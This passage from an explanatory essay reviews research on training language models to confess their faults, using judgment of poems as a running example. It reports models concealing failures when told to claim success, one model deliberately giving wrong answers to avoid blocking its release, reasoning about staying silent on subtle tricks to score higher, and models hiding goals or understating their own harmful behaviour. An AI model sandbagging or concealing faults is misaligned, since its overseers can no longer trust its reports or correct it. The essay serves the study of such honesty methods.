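where x is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Statisticians call the squared part the Brier score. If the model's real estimate is 70%, reporting 70% earns .79 on average, while reporting a more flattering 10% earns only .43. No other report earns more than the real estimate. The drawbacks are that readers would have to judge a great many poems, and that the model would learn to be honest only about their preferences.

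### Faults that nobody points out

A model can't confess to a fault it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't recognise its mistake. A model that can't tell a flat stanza from a good one could therefore give an honest confession that leaves out the flat stanza.

Models miss some faults, however, only because they don't check for them. An independent programmer tried to reproduce OpenAI's results with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a similar task with sentences of 12 and 18 words. In related tests, models without confession training made far fewer wrong confessions when told to number every word before confessing. Larger models were more likely to count without being told. Before confessing to faults in a poem, a model could write down the main image of each stanza,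 which might help it notice a repeated image but not a dull one.

In the reproduction, the small model's confessions became more truthful over 100 training steps, although it still met the word limits in only about 10% of its answers. The confessions stayed truthful when the instructions warned that failed answers would count against it. But when the instructions told it always to claim full success, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. The experiment is weaker evidence about deliberate cheating, because the model never discovered the trick with the labels by itself. The programmer had to tell it to write a count after each sentence, and it may have written the wrong numbers out of confusion.

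One critic, replying to the post by Barak and colleagues, raised a second objection. An admission shows the judge where to look, but a report that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the work itself. A model might learn to report whatever a person would conclude from a quick look at the answer. The critic thought confessions would help with blatant cheating but expected less from them on tasks where success is hard to define, which include judging a poem.

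An example from the same debate shows how a model could score higher by staying silent. Suppose a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing a subtle trick on its own, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and deducting one point. Admitting the trick then loses 0.05 points on average. Silence loses less unless the penalty for leaving out the trick is at least 50 points. OpenAI's researchers replied that they were adding a heavy penalty for such omissions and looking at ways to give the judge more computing time than the model. They also argued that a model that can't predict what the judge will notice is safer admitting everything. This seems right for tricks that leave evidence, but more computing time won't correct a judge's bad taste in poems.

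Even a good judge may reward answers to the wrong questions. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to what they didn't think to ask about. A confession about the ferry poem could list the length, subject and rhyme scheme correctly without considering whether the poem needed a third stanza.

### Whether the training makes models more honest

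GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well even before OpenAI trained it to. A researcher at Anthropic, whose group had worked on similar methods, argued that the training had probably made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest. OpenAI's team then checked the cases where the model had failed to confess before training and found none in which it had intentionally left something out, so there was apparently little dishonesty to remove, at least on those tests.

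Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, and their results fit this explanation. Training made the model more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken a particular instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. The confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the model had deliberately given wrong answers because a high score would have stopped its release. In most of the missed cases, it admitted that the answers were wrong but not why it had given them. OpenAI's researchers think that honesty may have improved as well, but more thorough confessions would be useful even if it hadn't.

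A better test uses a model that lies. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to report honestly on themselves, and honest answers rose from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models trained to lie. The group also trained the model to use a section of its output reserved for honest statements, but this worked no better than training its ordinary answers to be honest. This result is some evidence against the idea behind confessions, although the experiments differed from OpenAI's in several ways and don't rule it out.

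In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a simpler method. They trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The habit carried over to other situations, where the model admitted to hidden goals researchers had given it. The drawback is that the training also teaches the model to make mistakes.

In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it already made. They compared the resulting model with a version trained on wrong answers GPT-4.1 would never have given.

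| | Trained on supplied mistakes | Trained on its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers admitted, minus share of right answers disowned, when told to conceal mistakes | 48 points | 5 points |
| Errors on questions the original model got right | 48% | 11% |

Training on the model's own mistakes reduced its accuracy much less than training on supplied ones, but little of the honesty remained when the model was told to conceal its mistakes. Neither of the two explanations the researchers tested accounted for this. Both versions rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere, but the version trained on its own mistakes rejected only 47% of its own wrong answers, and the version trained on supplied mistakes only 27%. The results come from one model and mostly from one training run per version. If they extend to poetry, a developer could train a model to admit weak stanzas by planting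 bad ones in its poems, but the model might then write more bad stanzas.

### Asking for faults without the training

Another approach, which takes less work, is to add a section for faults to the model's report. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested this with GPT-5.6-sol. In each of 100 cases, the model read a record of work in which an important database query had never returned its results, then answered a question that only those results could settle. Rocchia asked it to attach a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 cases the model stated in this section that nothing was unresolved, and an earlier run gave almost the same figure.

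The model could detect the problem, since it said yes every time Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing. But the record mentioned the missing results in only 30 cases, and in all 30 the main answer mentioned them too, so the record revealed nothing new. Adding "Be honest in your response" instead of asking for a record worked better, reducing the number of answers that left out the problem from 73 to 9, though most of the answers that mentioned it did so only as a caveat and still relied on the old data.

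Rocchia wrote the software whose format he was testing, and the study covers one model and one kind of task. It isn't a direct test of OpenAI's method, because the model wrote the record along with its answer and was neither trained nor separately rewarded for being honest in the record. But a user who asks for a poem followed by a list of its weaknesses is doing much the same as Rocchia did, and shouldn't take an answer of "none" as evidence that the poem has no weaknesses.

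The wording of a question can also make an admission easier. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models understate their own harmful behaviour when asked about it directly, but understate it much less when asked how AI assistants in general behave. People may likewise be readier to say that poets overwrite than that they themselves do. The indirect answers still predicted each model's behaviour poorly, with a correlation of .16, compared with .04 for the direct answers. The indirect answers seem to reflect what the models have learned about AI assistants, so they may be of little use for judging a particular model, and of even less use for judging a particular poem.

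Admissions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, though nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of cases. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without special training. But if a model admits faults this readily, its admission that the third stanza is weak is poor evidence that the stanza is weak. OpenAI's reward is meant to discourage false admissions by scoring the accuracy of every finding. For a poem, this again requires a judge that can tell whether the stanza is weak.
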